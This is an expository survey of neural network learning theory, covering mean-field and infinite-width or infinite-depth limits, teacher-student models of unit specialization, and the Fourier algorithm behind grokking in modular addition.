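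These equations are self-consistent, meaning that the averages and the paths of the units determine each other. One can solve them by guessing the averages, sampling many paths, recomputing the averages from those paths, and repeating until the averages stop changing. This takes a lot of memory because each average must be stored for every pair of inputs at every pair of times. With $P$ examples and $T$ time steps, each average has $(PT)^2$ entries. For 100 examples and 100 steps, that is 100 million entries, which is manageable. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and 1,000 steps, it is $2.5\times10^{15}$ per layer, while the matrix of weights between two layers of 2,048 units has about 4 million entries.

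Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, describe theories of this kind as often accurate but mathematically complex. For a realistic data set, training the network takes far less computation than using the theory to predict what the network does. DMFT is useful mainly because it establishes that a deep network can have a deterministic limit in which features change, and identifies the averages that control that limit.

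### Carrying the learning rate from narrow to wide networks

If a network's training approaches a limit as its width grows, its best learning rate, divided by the known factor of $n$, should approach a limit too. This is the reasoning behind tuning a small network and reusing its settings in a large one.

Yang and colleagues (2022) trained transformers of different widths on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. Simon and colleagues report that the best learning rate fell as the networks got wider under the standard scaling, but stayed nearly constant under µP.

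This result is a less decisive test of the infinite-width theory than it looks. The best learning rate can be the same at two widths even if the networks differ in their losses and in what they have learned. The theory also predicts that the best learning rate eventually settles, but not that it does so at the widths people use, which are far smaller than the number of training examples. Simon and colleagues cite three later studies (Noci et al., 2024; Ghosh et al., 2025; Hayou, 2025) as evidence that a few statistics of the network's spectra settle quickly as width grows and approximately determine the best settings. That would explain why transfer works at modest widths, but it is not yet a derivation.

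### Two ways to make a network infinitely deep

Most modern networks are residual, meaning that each layer adds its result to a running total instead of replacing it. If the layers' contributions had random signs and a fixed size, the total would grow as $\sqrt L$, where $L$ is the number of layers, so theorists scale the contributions down more in deeper networks.

With 100 layers, dividing each layer's contribution by $\sqrt L$ gives steps of size 0.1. If their directions are random, the steps add up to about 1, and the running total follows a random walk from layer to layer. Dividing by $L$ instead gives steps of size 0.01, which add up to only about 0.1 if their directions are random but to 1 if they are coordinated, so in the limit the total changes smoothly with depth. Simon and colleagues cite Dey and colleagues (2025) for the finding that transformers with these two scalings converge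 to qualitatively different solutions. They add that it isn't clear which limit is more important.

Yao, Wu and Gao (2025), in *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks*, studied the random-walk version, with a factor of $1/\sqrt L$ between layers and µP for the width. They focused mainly on the reuse of each weight in the forward and backward passes, which is why DMFT requires response functions. They proved that the effect of this reuse shrinks as $1/n$ before training, but that part of it remains at infinite width once training begins.

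Increasing depth removes the remaining effect of using the same weights in the forward and backward passes. In a network with $L$ layers, each layer contributes about $1/L$ to what the network learns, while this effect contributes only about $1/L^2$ per layer. Over 100 layers, these add up to about 1 and 0.01, respectively. At infinite depth, a theory can therefore treat the weights in the backward pass as if they were independent of those in the forward pass.

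Yao and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with residual networks of width 128. They compared ordinary training with a version that used separate weights in the backward pass. These weights were initialized by an independent random draw and then received the same updates as the forward weights. The two kinds of training gave closely matching losses with the $1/\sqrt L$ factor, even at moderate depth, but not without it. In a separate comparison, after 30 passes through the data, the difference between finite networks and the limit was consistent with $1/L + 1/n$.

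This is good evidence that networks that learn features can approach an infinite limit on real images. But the theorem requires the added part of each residual step to contain only one layer of weights, and in transformers it usually contains more. Transformers can also grow in other ways, such as in the number of attention heads, which move information between tokens, and each direction of growth may need its own limit.

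### The Discretization Hypothesis

All these limits are useful only if real networks are noisy approximations to them, an assumption called the Discretization Hypothesis. Simon and colleagues compare a network to a numerical solution of a differential equation. A finer grid takes more computation but gives a result closer to the true solution, and greater width and depth would similarly take more computation but bring a network closer to the limit. Step size, batch size and the amount of data might work the same way.

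On this view, finite size usually makes a network worse and is worth accepting only because it saves data, memory, time or computation. The hypothesis would be false if finite size had a general benefit that no other method could provide.

Several apparent benefits fail this test. Aitchison found representation learning only in finite Bayesian networks, but it doesn't require finite width when the output scale is $1/n$. Large learning rates sometimes improve a network, but Simon and colleagues report that, when every step uses the full data set, infinitely small steps closely reproduce the path of training if one adds a penalty on the curvature of the loss. The benefit then comes from the penalty, which a developer could in principle add directly.

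The words "no other method" also make the hypothesis hard to refute, since a critic has to rule out every alternative. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has stated it precisely or proved it. More immediately, there may be more than one infinite network to approximate, since the two depth limits already give different solutions. If width goes to infinity while the data set stays fixed, the model can fit its training data perfectly, and the limit no longer describes how the loss depends on model size. To describe that dependence, theorists have to let width and data grow together, and the result can depend on the ratio between them.

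### When only a few units have a role

The three-direction example has about 67 student units for each role. A real network might implement a mechanism only once, with a few units, or it might use the same units for many features. This is the most serious objection to treating a trained network as a population, because the law of large numbers is only accurate when averaging over many units.

Suppose each of 1,000 units takes one of 1,000 equally likely roles, independently of the others. About 37% of the roles will have no unit, and which ones are empty will change from run to run. With ten units per role on average, practically none will be empty, but the size of a typical group will still vary by about 30%. Interactions can help, since $U$ pushes units away from roles that others already fill. But if filling the roles depends on this repulsion, treating the units as independent is a poor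 approximation.

Göring and colleagues studied a case in which a few units account for most of what the network learns. The task was sparse parity, where the answer depends only on whether the number of negative values among a few particular inputs is even or odd. With 100 examples, no units were aligned with the target. With 1,000 examples, a few units had become strongly aligned, but most were still unaligned.

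The proposed explanation is a self-reinforcing process. Units that happen to start in a slightly better position receive larger updates, and as they improve, they reduce the error that drives updates to the others. Weight decay then keeps the rest near zero.

A simple theory that drew every unit independently from one shared distribution roughly predicted when learning would begin but greatly underestimated the improvement that followed. This theory describes the final state of noisy training at finite width, so its failure doesn't directly count against the mean-field equation. The failure does show that replacing a unit's neighbors with their average can miss the effects of a small, specialized minority of units.

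To fix this, they kept the averaging but gave each input coordinate its own adjustable variance, so that the distribution could give more weight to the relevant inputs. The theory then matched the measured error curves of networks with 512 hidden units. A few additional collective variables were enough, without any description of particular units. But these variables suit a task whose relevant features are individual input coordinates. For a language model, nobody knows in advance which variables to add.

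The distribution $\rho$ can describe shared units because it covers complete sets of weights, so a unit that responds to two features is just another kind of unit. 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs, so there may be far more kinds of unit than a typical layer has units. An average over units can still be accurate even if no kind occurs twice. For example, every unit in an untrained network is different, but the average that defines the network's kernel is nearly the same for every random seed.

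Averaging over units is accurate only when no small group of them contributes a large share of the quantity being predicted. Suppose each of the 10,000 units in a layer independently has a probability of 0.0005 of helping with a rare behavior that matters for one input in 2,000. The average loss hardly depends on the units that help, so a mean-field theory could predict it well. However, the expected number of these units is only five. That number would vary by about 45% between runs and would be zero in about one run in 150. The infinite-width limit gives the average strength of the rare behavior but doesn't determine whether a given network has it.

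## Statistical mechanics of units that specialize

The units of a student network gathered around three directions because a network with three units had produced the training answers. Physicists use this setup, in which one network learns from another's answers, to calculate when a network's units take on different roles and how much data that takes.

### Overlaps between a student and a teacher

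A teacher network with fixed weights labels random inputs, and a student network trains on the labelled examples. Because the theorist knows the teacher's weights, they can easily check what each student unit has learned. In the simplest version, both networks are committee machines, which have one hidden layer and give every unit in it the same fixed output weight. A committee machine is "soft" if its units respond smoothly and their sum is the output, and "hard" if each unit outputs $+1$ or $-1$ and the majority determines the network's output.

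Let each input have $d$ independent Gaussian coordinates with variance 1. Let $w_i$ be the weights of student unit $i$ and $w^*_m$ those of teacher unit $m$. The overlaps, in the notation of *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (2019), are

$$R_{im} = w_i\cdot w^*_m,\qquad Q_{ij} = w_i\cdot w_j,\qquad T_{lm} = w^*_l\cdot w^*_m.$$

These are order parameters, a few numbers that summarize the state of a large system. $R_{im}$ is large when student unit $i$ points the same way as teacher unit $m$. The test error depends only on the joint distribution of the totals $w_i\cdot x$ and $w^*_m\cdot x$, as *Phase diagram of Stochastic Gradient Descent in high-dimensional two-layer neural networks* (2022) points out. For Gaussian inputs, these totals are jointly Gaussian, and the overlaps are their covariances. With two units in each network and $d = 1{,}000$, training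 changes 2,000 weights but only seven overlaps.

Saad and Solla (1995), in *Online Learning in Soft Committee Machines*, studied how the overlaps change in online learning, where every step uses a new example. With $d$ input coordinates, one step changes an overlap by only about $1/d$, so over $d$ steps the randomness of the examples averages out and the overlaps follow smooth curves. The solution for these curves becomes exact as $d$ grows, for any number of hidden units (Saad and Solla, *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*).

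The averages in this theory are therefore over examples and input coordinates, because two hidden units are too few to average over. This shows that a statistical theory of a network doesn't have to average over its units, though it isn't a counterexample to premise 1, which is about wide networks.

### Two units on a plateau

Suppose the teacher has two perpendicular weight vectors of length 1, and the student has two units with small random weights. Let $\phi(z) = \mathrm{erf}(z/\sqrt2)$, an S-shaped function that runs from $-1$ to $1$. Half the average squared error is then

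$$E = \frac1\pi\Big[\sum_{i,j}A(Q_{ij}) + \sum_{l,m}A(T_{lm}) - 2\sum_{i,m}A(R_{im})\Big],$$

where $A$ divides an overlap by $\sqrt{(1+a)(1+b)}$, with $a$ and $b$ the squared lengths of the two weight vectors involved, and takes the arcsine of the result.

Early in training, gradient descent pushes both student units toward the sum of the teacher's two vectors, because moving in that direction helps match both. While the student units remain identical, the error is lowest at $w_1 = w_2 = (w^*_1+w^*_2)/\sqrt6$, where it plateaus.

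| Stage | $R_{11}$ and $R_{22}$ | $R_{12}$ and $R_{21}$ | $Q_{12}$ | Error $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.33 |
| Plateau | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.012 |
| End | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

So two identical units can remove about 96% of the error, and only the remainder requires them to differ. To see how they come to differ, move them apart by a small amount $\delta$, adding $\delta(w^*_1-w^*_2)$ to one and subtracting it from the other. The error becomes approximately

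$$E \approx 0.0116 - 0.13\,\delta^2.$$

The plateau is a saddle, where the error rises if the units move together in either direction along their common line but falls if they separate. The slope is proportional to $\delta$, so $\delta$ grows exponentially from the small difference left by the random start. That difference is proportional to $1/\sqrt d$, so the escape time grows roughly as $\tfrac12\ln d$. A student with 10,000 input coordinates needs about twice as many examples per coordinate to leave the plateau as one with 100.

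The sign of $\delta$ decides which student unit matches which teacher unit, so another run could swap the ones and zeros in the last row of the table. This is the same kind of outcome as the ball rolling into one of two valleys, which a series in $1/n$ could not describe. Here a few overlaps describe it completely.

How long the plateau lasts also depends on the training method. In *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*, Inoue, Park and Okada found that ordinary gradient descent takes longer to break the symmetry when the teacher's weight vectors are more alike. Natural gradient descent, which adjusts each step for how strongly the weights affect the output, had no plateaus when the learning rate was very small.

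### What the replica method averages over

Physicists also ask how well any learner could do with a fixed set of $P$ examples. They consider every possible student, weighted by how probable it makes the data $\mathcal{D}$, and add up the weights:

$$Z(\mathcal{D}) = \int p(w)\prod_{\mu=1}^{P}p(y_\mu\,|\,x_\mu,w)\,dw.$$

The best achievable test error follows from $\ln Z$, which varies between random data sets, so we need its average. Taking the logarithm of the average $Z$ instead would give the wrong answer. Suppose $Z$ is 1 for 99 data sets out of 100 and a million for the other one. The average of $\ln Z$ is 0.14, close to the typical value of 0, while the logarithm of the average $Z$ is 9.2, which isn't close to $\ln Z$ for any of the data sets.

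Averages of logarithms are hard to calculate, and the replica method avoids them with the identity

$$\mathbb{E}[\ln Z] = \lim_{s\to0}\frac1s\ln\mathbb{E}[Z^s].$$

When $s$ is a whole number, $Z^s$ describes $s$ copies of the student, called replicas, that share the same data. Averaging over the data links the replicas only through overlaps. Theorists solve the problem for whole $s$ and then extend the formula to $s = 0$, a step that has no general proof. Aubin, Maillard and colleagues (2018), in *The committee machine*, proved the resulting formula for a class of two-layer networks by a different method, although their proof relies on one unproven technical assumption.

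Each replica is a whole network with its own version of every hidden unit, so the average over data sets leaves the units distinct. This average is easy to confuse with an average over units, since both involve many similar copies. *Statistical physics and practical training of soft-committee machines* distinguishes replicas from units by using superscripts for replicas and subscripts for units.

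A separate simplifying assumption is that every matched student-teacher pair has the same overlap $R$ and every unmatched pair has the same overlap $S$. The difference $R-S$ measures specialization. In the two-unit example, it rises from 0 on the plateau to 1 at the end, while the average of all four overlaps rises only from 0.41 to 0.5. A theory that kept only this average would therefore show little sign of specialization.

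### How much data specialization takes

Aubin and colleagues applied the replica formula to hard committee machines, using the same architecture for student and teacher. For two units with Gaussian weights, specialization begins at about 2.04 examples per input coordinate. With fewer examples, even the best possible learner can't tell that the teacher has two different weight vectors. Beyond that point, the two student units become different and the error drops quickly. The transition is continuous, so the difference between the units grows from zero without a jump. A practical algorithm called approximate message passing, which repeatedly refines an estimate of every weight, closely matched these predictions on ten random problems with 10,000 coordinates each.

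With many units the transition becomes abrupt. For $n$ units, where $n$ is large but much smaller than $d$, the best possible error stays near 0.28 (random guessing would give 0.5) until there are about $7.65\,nd$ examples, then drops to a much lower value. For 100 units and 10,000 coordinates, the drop happens at about 7.7 million examples.

But message passing stays at 0.28. Aubin and colleagues calculated that it can't find the specialized solution until the number of examples is of order $n^2d$, or about 100 million here, ignoring constant factors. Many researchers conjecture that no efficient algorithm does better on such problems. If so, over a wide range of dataset sizes, the data determine each unit's role but no efficient algorithm can recover it.

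Aubin and colleagues show that linear networks have no specialization transition. For soft committee machines, *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* finds a continuous transition for two units and an abrupt one for three or more. *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine* (2025) instead finds a continuous transition. Beyond it, the learning curves for 10 units and a million units coincide once the amount of data is suitably rescaled. So the number of units alone doesn't determine whether the transition is abrupt, and extreme width doesn't prevent specialization.

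### Why some hidden directions are harder to find

A student can also get stuck before it has found any useful direction. Suppose the answer depends only on $u\cdot x$ for one hidden direction $u$, and let $m$ be a student unit's overlap with $u$. At a random start, $m$ is about $1/\sqrt d$. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, showed that the amount of data needed to find $u$ depends on the lowest power of $m$ in the expansion of the average loss around $m = 0$. They call this power, $k$, the information exponent.

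Training increases the overlap $m$ at a rate proportional to $m^{k-1}$. When $k = 1$, the push toward $u$ is strong from the start. When $k = 2$, the overlap grows exponentially, as $\delta$ did on the plateau. When $k$ is 3 or more, the push is extremely weak at first.

A rough argument gives the number of examples needed for $k\geq3$. With steps of normal size, the overlap would take about $d\cdot d^{(k-2)/2}$ examples to grow. But each noisy step also moves the weights in the other $d-1$ directions, which dilutes the overlap. To keep this dilution smaller than the growth, the steps must shrink by another factor of $d^{(k-2)/2}$, which raises the total to about $d^{k-1}$. Ignoring constant factors, $d=100$ requires about 10,000 examples for $k=3$ and a million for $k=4$, compared with $d\ln d$, or about 460, for $k=2$.

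The quadratic target that a fixed kernel needed so many examples to learn has $k = 2$. Its possible directions spanned 5,049 dimensions for the kernel, but a unit that can turn needs only some multiple of 460 examples. For the third-degree target, the kernel faces 171,600 dimensions, while the unit needs some multiple of 10,000 examples. Learning features saves a great deal of data in both cases, though much less than one might hope given that $u$ has only 100 coordinates.

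Ben Arous and colleagues also found that, except on the easiest tasks, the initial search uses almost all the data. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $k = 3$, the overlap starts near 0.01, and raising it to 0.1 takes about 90% of the examples. After that, learning is fast and predictable. A loss curve could therefore look flat for most of a run while the network slowly approaches a feature.

### Networks as wide as their input

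The classical calculations require far fewer units than input coordinates. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) removed this restriction in *Statistical physics of deep learning*. In their model, the width is proportional to $d$ and the number of examples to $d^2$, so there are about as many examples as weights. The teacher has random weights, the inputs are Gaussian, and the student has the same architecture and makes the best possible use of the data.

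A table of overlaps between 100 student units and 100 teacher units has 10,000 entries. To reduce it, Barbier and colleagues assume that each student unit can match at most one teacher unit, and they renumber the units so that matched pairs line up. They can safely ignore the choice of numbering because the possible numberings of 100 units contribute only $\ln(100!)\approx364$ to a quantity that grows with the number of examples, and there are tens or hundreds of thousands of examples.

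They then average the matched overlaps over the large group of units whose teacher counterparts have the same output weight $v$, which gives the order parameter $\mathcal{Q}(v)$.

The theory predicts two phases. With little data, the student learns the best quadratic approximation to the teacher, and no student unit matches a particular teacher unit. Above a threshold amount of data, student units begin to match teacher units, starting with the teacher units that have the largest output weights. If the output weights take a few distinct sizes, each size has its own transition. In deeper networks, the earlier layers can specialize before the later ones.

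Barbier and colleagues tested the one-layer theory on students with 200 inputs and 100 hidden units, averaging over 12 random problems per point. They sampled weights with probability proportional to how well the weights explain the data. The errors and overlaps closely followed the predicted curves, but these runs started near the teacher's weights. When the output weights had a few distinct values and the runs started from random weights, the student quickly reached the unspecialized error and stayed there for a time that grew exponentially with $d$. For Gaussian output weights, the tests were inconclusive about whether training gets stuck. The thresholds therefore mark how much data would be enough in principle, without guaranteeing that ordinary training succeeds with that much.

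For purely quadratic units, the theory's equations seem to predict specialization when the network is narrower than its input, but a rigorous result rules it out. Barbier and colleagues suspect numerical error, since the solutions with and without specialization differ by at most about 1% in the quantity that decides between them, but they can't exclude a flaw in the approximation. Their theory also doesn't describe how training proceeds. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) addresses this for wide student networks trained on each example once, with fixed output weights.

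Göring and colleagues' simple mean-field model of noisy training doesn't require a matching teacher network. Its order parameter measures how strongly the target is present in the network's average output. Below a critical amount of data, or above a critical level of noise, the order parameter is zero in the only stable solution, and the units have no preferred direction. When data increases or noise falls past the critical point, this solution becomes unstable and the units begin to align.

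In the test, the answer depended on 4 of 35 inputs, and only 9 of the 512 trained units became strongly correlated with the answer. The plain version of the theory, which underestimated the improvement after the transition, also predicts that adding irrelevant inputs lowers the tolerable noise. The version with a separate variance for each input matched the trained networks across noise levels and data sizes. In this version, the tolerable noise doesn't depend on the number of irrelevant inputs, although the proof assumes that a small preference for the relevant inputs has already appeared.

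*Dynamical decoupling of generalization and overfitting in large two-layer networks* (Montanari and Urbani, 2025) instead follows training through time, and Göring and colleagues class it with dynamical theories such as DMFT. As the title indicates, it studies how learning that generalizes separates from learning that overfits, rather than how individual units are matched.

### Where the list of roles comes from

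These theories are further evidence that premise 2 is wrong about differences in kind. Premise 2 is that averages suffice only where the differences between units do not matter, but $\mathcal{Q}(v)$ is an average over many units and correctly describes which groups of them have taken on a role. The theories also give the amount of data that units need to specialize, which the earlier three-direction example did not.

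Most of the results above fit a narrower version of the premise, that averages can describe units with different jobs only when the theorist already knows what those jobs might be. Calculating $R_{im}$ requires knowing $w^*_m$. Barbier and colleagues build in the matching of student units to teacher units, and Göring and colleagues assume that relevant features are individual input coordinates. The population equation for units doesn't require knowing the possible jobs in advance, but it is too large to solve unless the data have some symmetry. Overlaps make the problem small because the teacher already supplies the directions to track.

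One reply is that measurements of the data could take the teacher's place. For the quadratic target with Gaussian inputs, $y = (u\cdot x)^2-1$, a short calculation gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,(xx^\top - I)\big] = 2\,uu^\top.$$

Anyone with enough labelled examples can estimate the left-hand side and obtain $u$ from it, without training a network or knowing what generated the labels. The theorist could then define overlaps with $u$ and predict when a student will learn it.

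With several directions, this average reveals the space they span but not always the individual directions. If $y = (u_1\cdot x)^2 + (u_2\cdot x)^2 - 2$, any other perpendicular pair in the same plane gives the same function, so the two directions have no separate roles. Individual roles show up only in averages of third or higher order, which take more data to estimate. This is why the student networks studied by Barbier and colleagues can learn a quadratic approximation before any unit has specialized.

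The reply is sound in principle, but it has only been worked out for targets that depend on a few directions in simple inputs. Simon and colleagues count such targets among the solvable settings of deep learning theory, but concede that real data distributions "have defied simple characterization". Barbier and colleagues report that an extension of their theory also holds for images of handwritten digits. Those inputs are realistic, but the teacher still defines the roles. For text, the measured correlations predicted a loss exponent but did not identify any feature. Until someone extracts a list of candidate features from natural data and uses it to predict specialization, taking the trained network apart is a more direct way to find its roles.

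## A case where the learned algorithm is known: modular addition

Researchers have worked out almost completely how one kind of small network performs modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number $P$. With $P = 113$, for example, 60 and 70 give 17. Most of the trained network's hidden units have an identifiable role, so we can compare each theory's predictions with what the units do.

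### A late jump in test accuracy

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small data sets generated by simple rules. In some cases, test accuracy rose from chance to perfect long after the network had fit its training data. They called this delayed generalization grokking.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied addition modulo $P = 113$ in a one-layer transformer with 512 hidden units. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low for around 10,000 passes through the data and then rose to nearly 100%. The jump required weight decay or some other penalty on complexity. With enough training data, the gap between training and test loss disappeared.

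### Adding by rotating

The network turns each number into an angle. For a whole-number frequency $k$, let $w = 2\pi k/P$, so that the number $a$ corresponds to the angle $wa$. The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues recovered has four steps:

1. Look up the sine and cosine of $wa$ and $wb$.
2. Combine them into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:
$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
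$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$
3. Give each possible answer $c$ the score
$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc).$$
4. Repeat this for several frequencies, add up the scores, and choose the answer with the highest total.

For a small example, let $P = 7$, $k = 1$, $a = 5$ and $b = 4$. Each unit of the number is worth $360/7 \approx 51.4$ degrees, so the two angles are 257.1 and 205.7 degrees. They add up to 462.9 degrees, which is the same direction as 102.9 degrees, or two steps around the circle. The scores are:

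| Answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The number 2 scores highest, and it is the remainder of 9 after division by 7. With $P = 113$, a single frequency barely separates the right answer, which scores 1, from the closest wrong answers, which score 0.998. Several frequencies together separate them much better, because a wrong answer that scores well at one frequency usually scores badly at another. The main network in the study used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores above 2.6.

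### Evidence that the network works this way

There are 56 distinct frequencies for $P = 113$. Nanda and colleagues found that only six were significant in the table that converts numbers into the network's internal representation, and that the later parts of the network made significant use of only five. For 433 of the 512 hidden units, a single frequency explained more than 85% of the unit's variation. The algorithm's formula, with one fitted coefficient per frequency, explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores.

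Interventions provide stronger evidence than these patterns. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%. The hidden layer passes its results to the output mainly along ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss, and removing them made the network worse than uniform guessing.

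This analysis took a lot of manual work on one main network, although other seeds, depths and prime moduli gave broadly similar results.

### Where averaging over units comes in

A network with one hidden layer of squaring units shows how many units can work together on one frequency. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023), by Andrey Gromov, gives explicit weights that solve the task approximately, with an error that shrinks as the network widens. Every weight vector is a wave, and each unit has its own phases, which shift its waves along the number line. For a given frequency, let unit $i$ have phases $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ for the two inputs and $\alpha_i+\beta_i$ for the output. Its contribution to the score of answer $c$ is

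$$\big[\cos(wa+\alpha_i)+\cos(wb+\beta_i)\big]^2\cos(wc+\alpha_i+\beta_i).$$

Multiplying this out gives $\tfrac12\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is the score we want, plus several unwanted terms. The wanted term is the same for every unit, but each unwanted term depends on the phases. If the phases are spread evenly, the unwanted terms cancel in the average over units.

With random phases, the unwanted part of one unit's contribution has a standard deviation of about 1, twice the size of the wanted part. Averaging over 44 units, the number that Nanda and colleagues found for frequency 14, would reduce it to about 0.15. But Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) proved in *Alternating Gradient Flows* that six units with the right phases can cancel the unwanted part exactly. Six random phases would leave an error of about 0.4. By coordinating phases, training can therefore remove the unwanted part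 with far fewer units than averaging would need.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, examined a trained network of 512 rectified linear units with $P = 23$. They found all 11 possible frequencies, with the phases in each frequency group spread nearly uniformly around the circle.

We can apply the replacement tests for premise 3, that feature learning makes the differences between units matter, to a very wide squaring network. If we replace its units with draws from a single Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance as the trained weights, the network gives every answer the same score. This is because every term in the output is an average of a product of three weights, and any such average is zero for a Gaussian with mean zero. If we instead redraw the units from the trained distribution, the function stays the same, up to an error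 that shrinks with width. Premise 3 is therefore true here of differences between kinds of unit but not, in a wide enough network, of differences between individual units.

### Why the features are waves

The task has an exact symmetry, because adding 5 to $a$ and subtracting 5 from $b$ leaves the answer unchanged. Shifting a wave along the number line changes only its phase. This makes waves a natural choice, but it doesn't prove that training will find them.

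One explanation relies on the margin, the gap between the right answer's score and the highest score of any wrong answer, for weights of a given total size. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani and colleagues, 2023) argues that networks with the largest margin on this task use Fourier features, which are waves of definite frequencies. The argument assumes that training maximizes the margin, and it describes the network at the end of training, not how it gets there. He and colleagues also note that the argument uses a non-standard measure of weight size.

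Kunin and colleagues instead derive the path that training takes. Their network starts with tiny weights, so at first no unit has much effect on the output. Each unit turns toward whatever correlates best with the remaining error and grows slowly, which produces a plateau in the loss. Once some units are large enough to affect the output, they grow quickly and the loss drops. This removes one frequency from the error, and the units that are still small turn toward the next.

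The order in which the network learns frequencies depends on how the data represent numbers. In this setup, the number $a$ is a fixed list of $P$ values shifted by $a$ places, and the network learns the list's frequencies from strongest to weakest. The test used $P = 20$, 18 hidden units, and a list made of three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. Each drop in the loss is proportional to the square of a wave's strength, so the three drops should account for about 76%, 19% and 5% of the initial loss. The growth rate depends on the cube of the strength, so halving the strength makes a unit of a given small size take about eight times as long to grow. A numerical simulation of the theory closely matched actual training.

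These results are for two-layer networks with squaring units, trained from tiny initial weights on all $P^2$ pairs. The theory also assumes that several units become large at the same time. Kunin and colleagues proved only for a simpler linear model that the theory matches gradient descent exactly in the limit of tiny initial weights.

Most experiments use a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, in which every frequency is equally strong, so the theory ranks them all equally. He et al. showed that within each unit of a two-layer network, the frequency that starts with the largest magnitude and the best-aligned phases grows fastest and eventually dominates. A unit's final frequency therefore varies by seed, but someone who knew the initial weights could often predict it.

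*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that some earlier work assumes waves are relevant by writing the weights in terms of them from the start. It instead uses statistics of the training data to derive which frequencies are selected. The teacher-student theories needed a list of possible roles in advance, and in modular addition that list comes from the symmetry.

### Why generalization comes late

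The theory of Kunin and colleagues covers training on every possible pair, which leaves nothing to test on, so it doesn't address the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing. Nanda and colleagues studied this delay by tracking how well the network performed using only the five frequencies it ended up with. This measure began to improve after about 1,400 passes, while the ordinary test loss stayed flat. Test loss dropped only after about 9,400 passes, when weight decay was removing what the network had memorized. The algorithm therefore formed gradually, before the sudden drop in test loss.

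But researchers can compute this measure only once they know the final frequencies. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers typically apply such measures to earlier stages of training in retrospect. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they could not predict when the jump would happen.

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, explain the delay using the difference between lazy and rich training. The network first fits the training data with its initial features, as kernel regression would, and only later learns features that generalize. They expect a delay when three conditions hold:

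- The leading modes of the initial neural tangent kernel match the answers poorly.
- There is enough data to generalize eventually, but not so much that test loss follows training loss throughout.
- Training starts in the lazy regime.

*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) formally analyzes a similar two-stage process, in which the network converges quickly to the lazy solution and then drifts slowly to the rich one. On this account, starting the network outside the lazy regime should remove the delay. Kumar and colleagues removed it this way in several settings, according to *Position* (2025). In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) similarly eliminated grokking on algorithmic data and induced it on images, language and molecules.

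However, *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) also reports grokking in linear regression, which has no hidden units to learn features. The lazy-to-rich transition may well be the right explanation for modular addition, but a late jump in test accuracy isn't enough to show that a model has learned features.

### A phase transition among the units

In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) leave out training time and study the state a network settles into after long training with added noise. They treat the units as independent draws from one distribution, which both depends on the remaining error and determines it. The order parameter is the strength of a given frequency in a unit's weights.

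When the noise is high, this distribution has one peak, at zero strength. As the noise falls, a second peak at a nonzero strength becomes more probable. At a critical noise level, some units move to the new peak while the rest stay at zero, much as droplets form in a vapor. Each unit that switches reduces the error, which makes the others less likely to switch, so the two groups coexist over a range of noise levels. For 1,000 units and $P = 401$, the theory predicts that this range runs from a noise variance of about 0.227 down to 0.175, and that the error falls by about 30% across it.

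This is another counterexample to premise 2, because a theory built on averages describes two kinds of unit in the same layer and predicts when the second kind appears.

The derivation simplifies the problem by using all $P^2$ pairs, adding a special penalty on the weights so that the equations for different frequencies separate, and replacing sums over the data with integrals. This last step removes the difference between training and test error. The theory therefore yields a sudden onset of feature learning, but not the long delay between fitting and generalizing. It also can't predict which frequencies a given network will use, because the symmetry makes all nonzero frequencies equivalent when $P$ is prime.

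### One algorithm or several

Small changes to the architecture can produce a different mechanism. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues call the algorithm described above the Clock. They found that similar networks often use another one, the Pizza, which starts from the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle:

$$\tfrac12\big[\cos(wa)+\cos(wb)\big] = \cos\!\Big(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big)\cos\!\Big(\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

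The sine coordinate has the same form. The midpoint lies at half the summed angle or directly opposite, and doubling its angle gives the right sum in both cases. But if $a$ and $b$ are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, the midpoint is close to the center, so the signal is weak and other frequencies have to compensate.

Zhong and colleagues found that the algorithm networks learned switched sharply between the Clock and the Pizza as width and attention strength varied. Many networks contained several imperfect copies of the Pizza. An infinite-width theory of one architecture may not describe how a narrower version computes.

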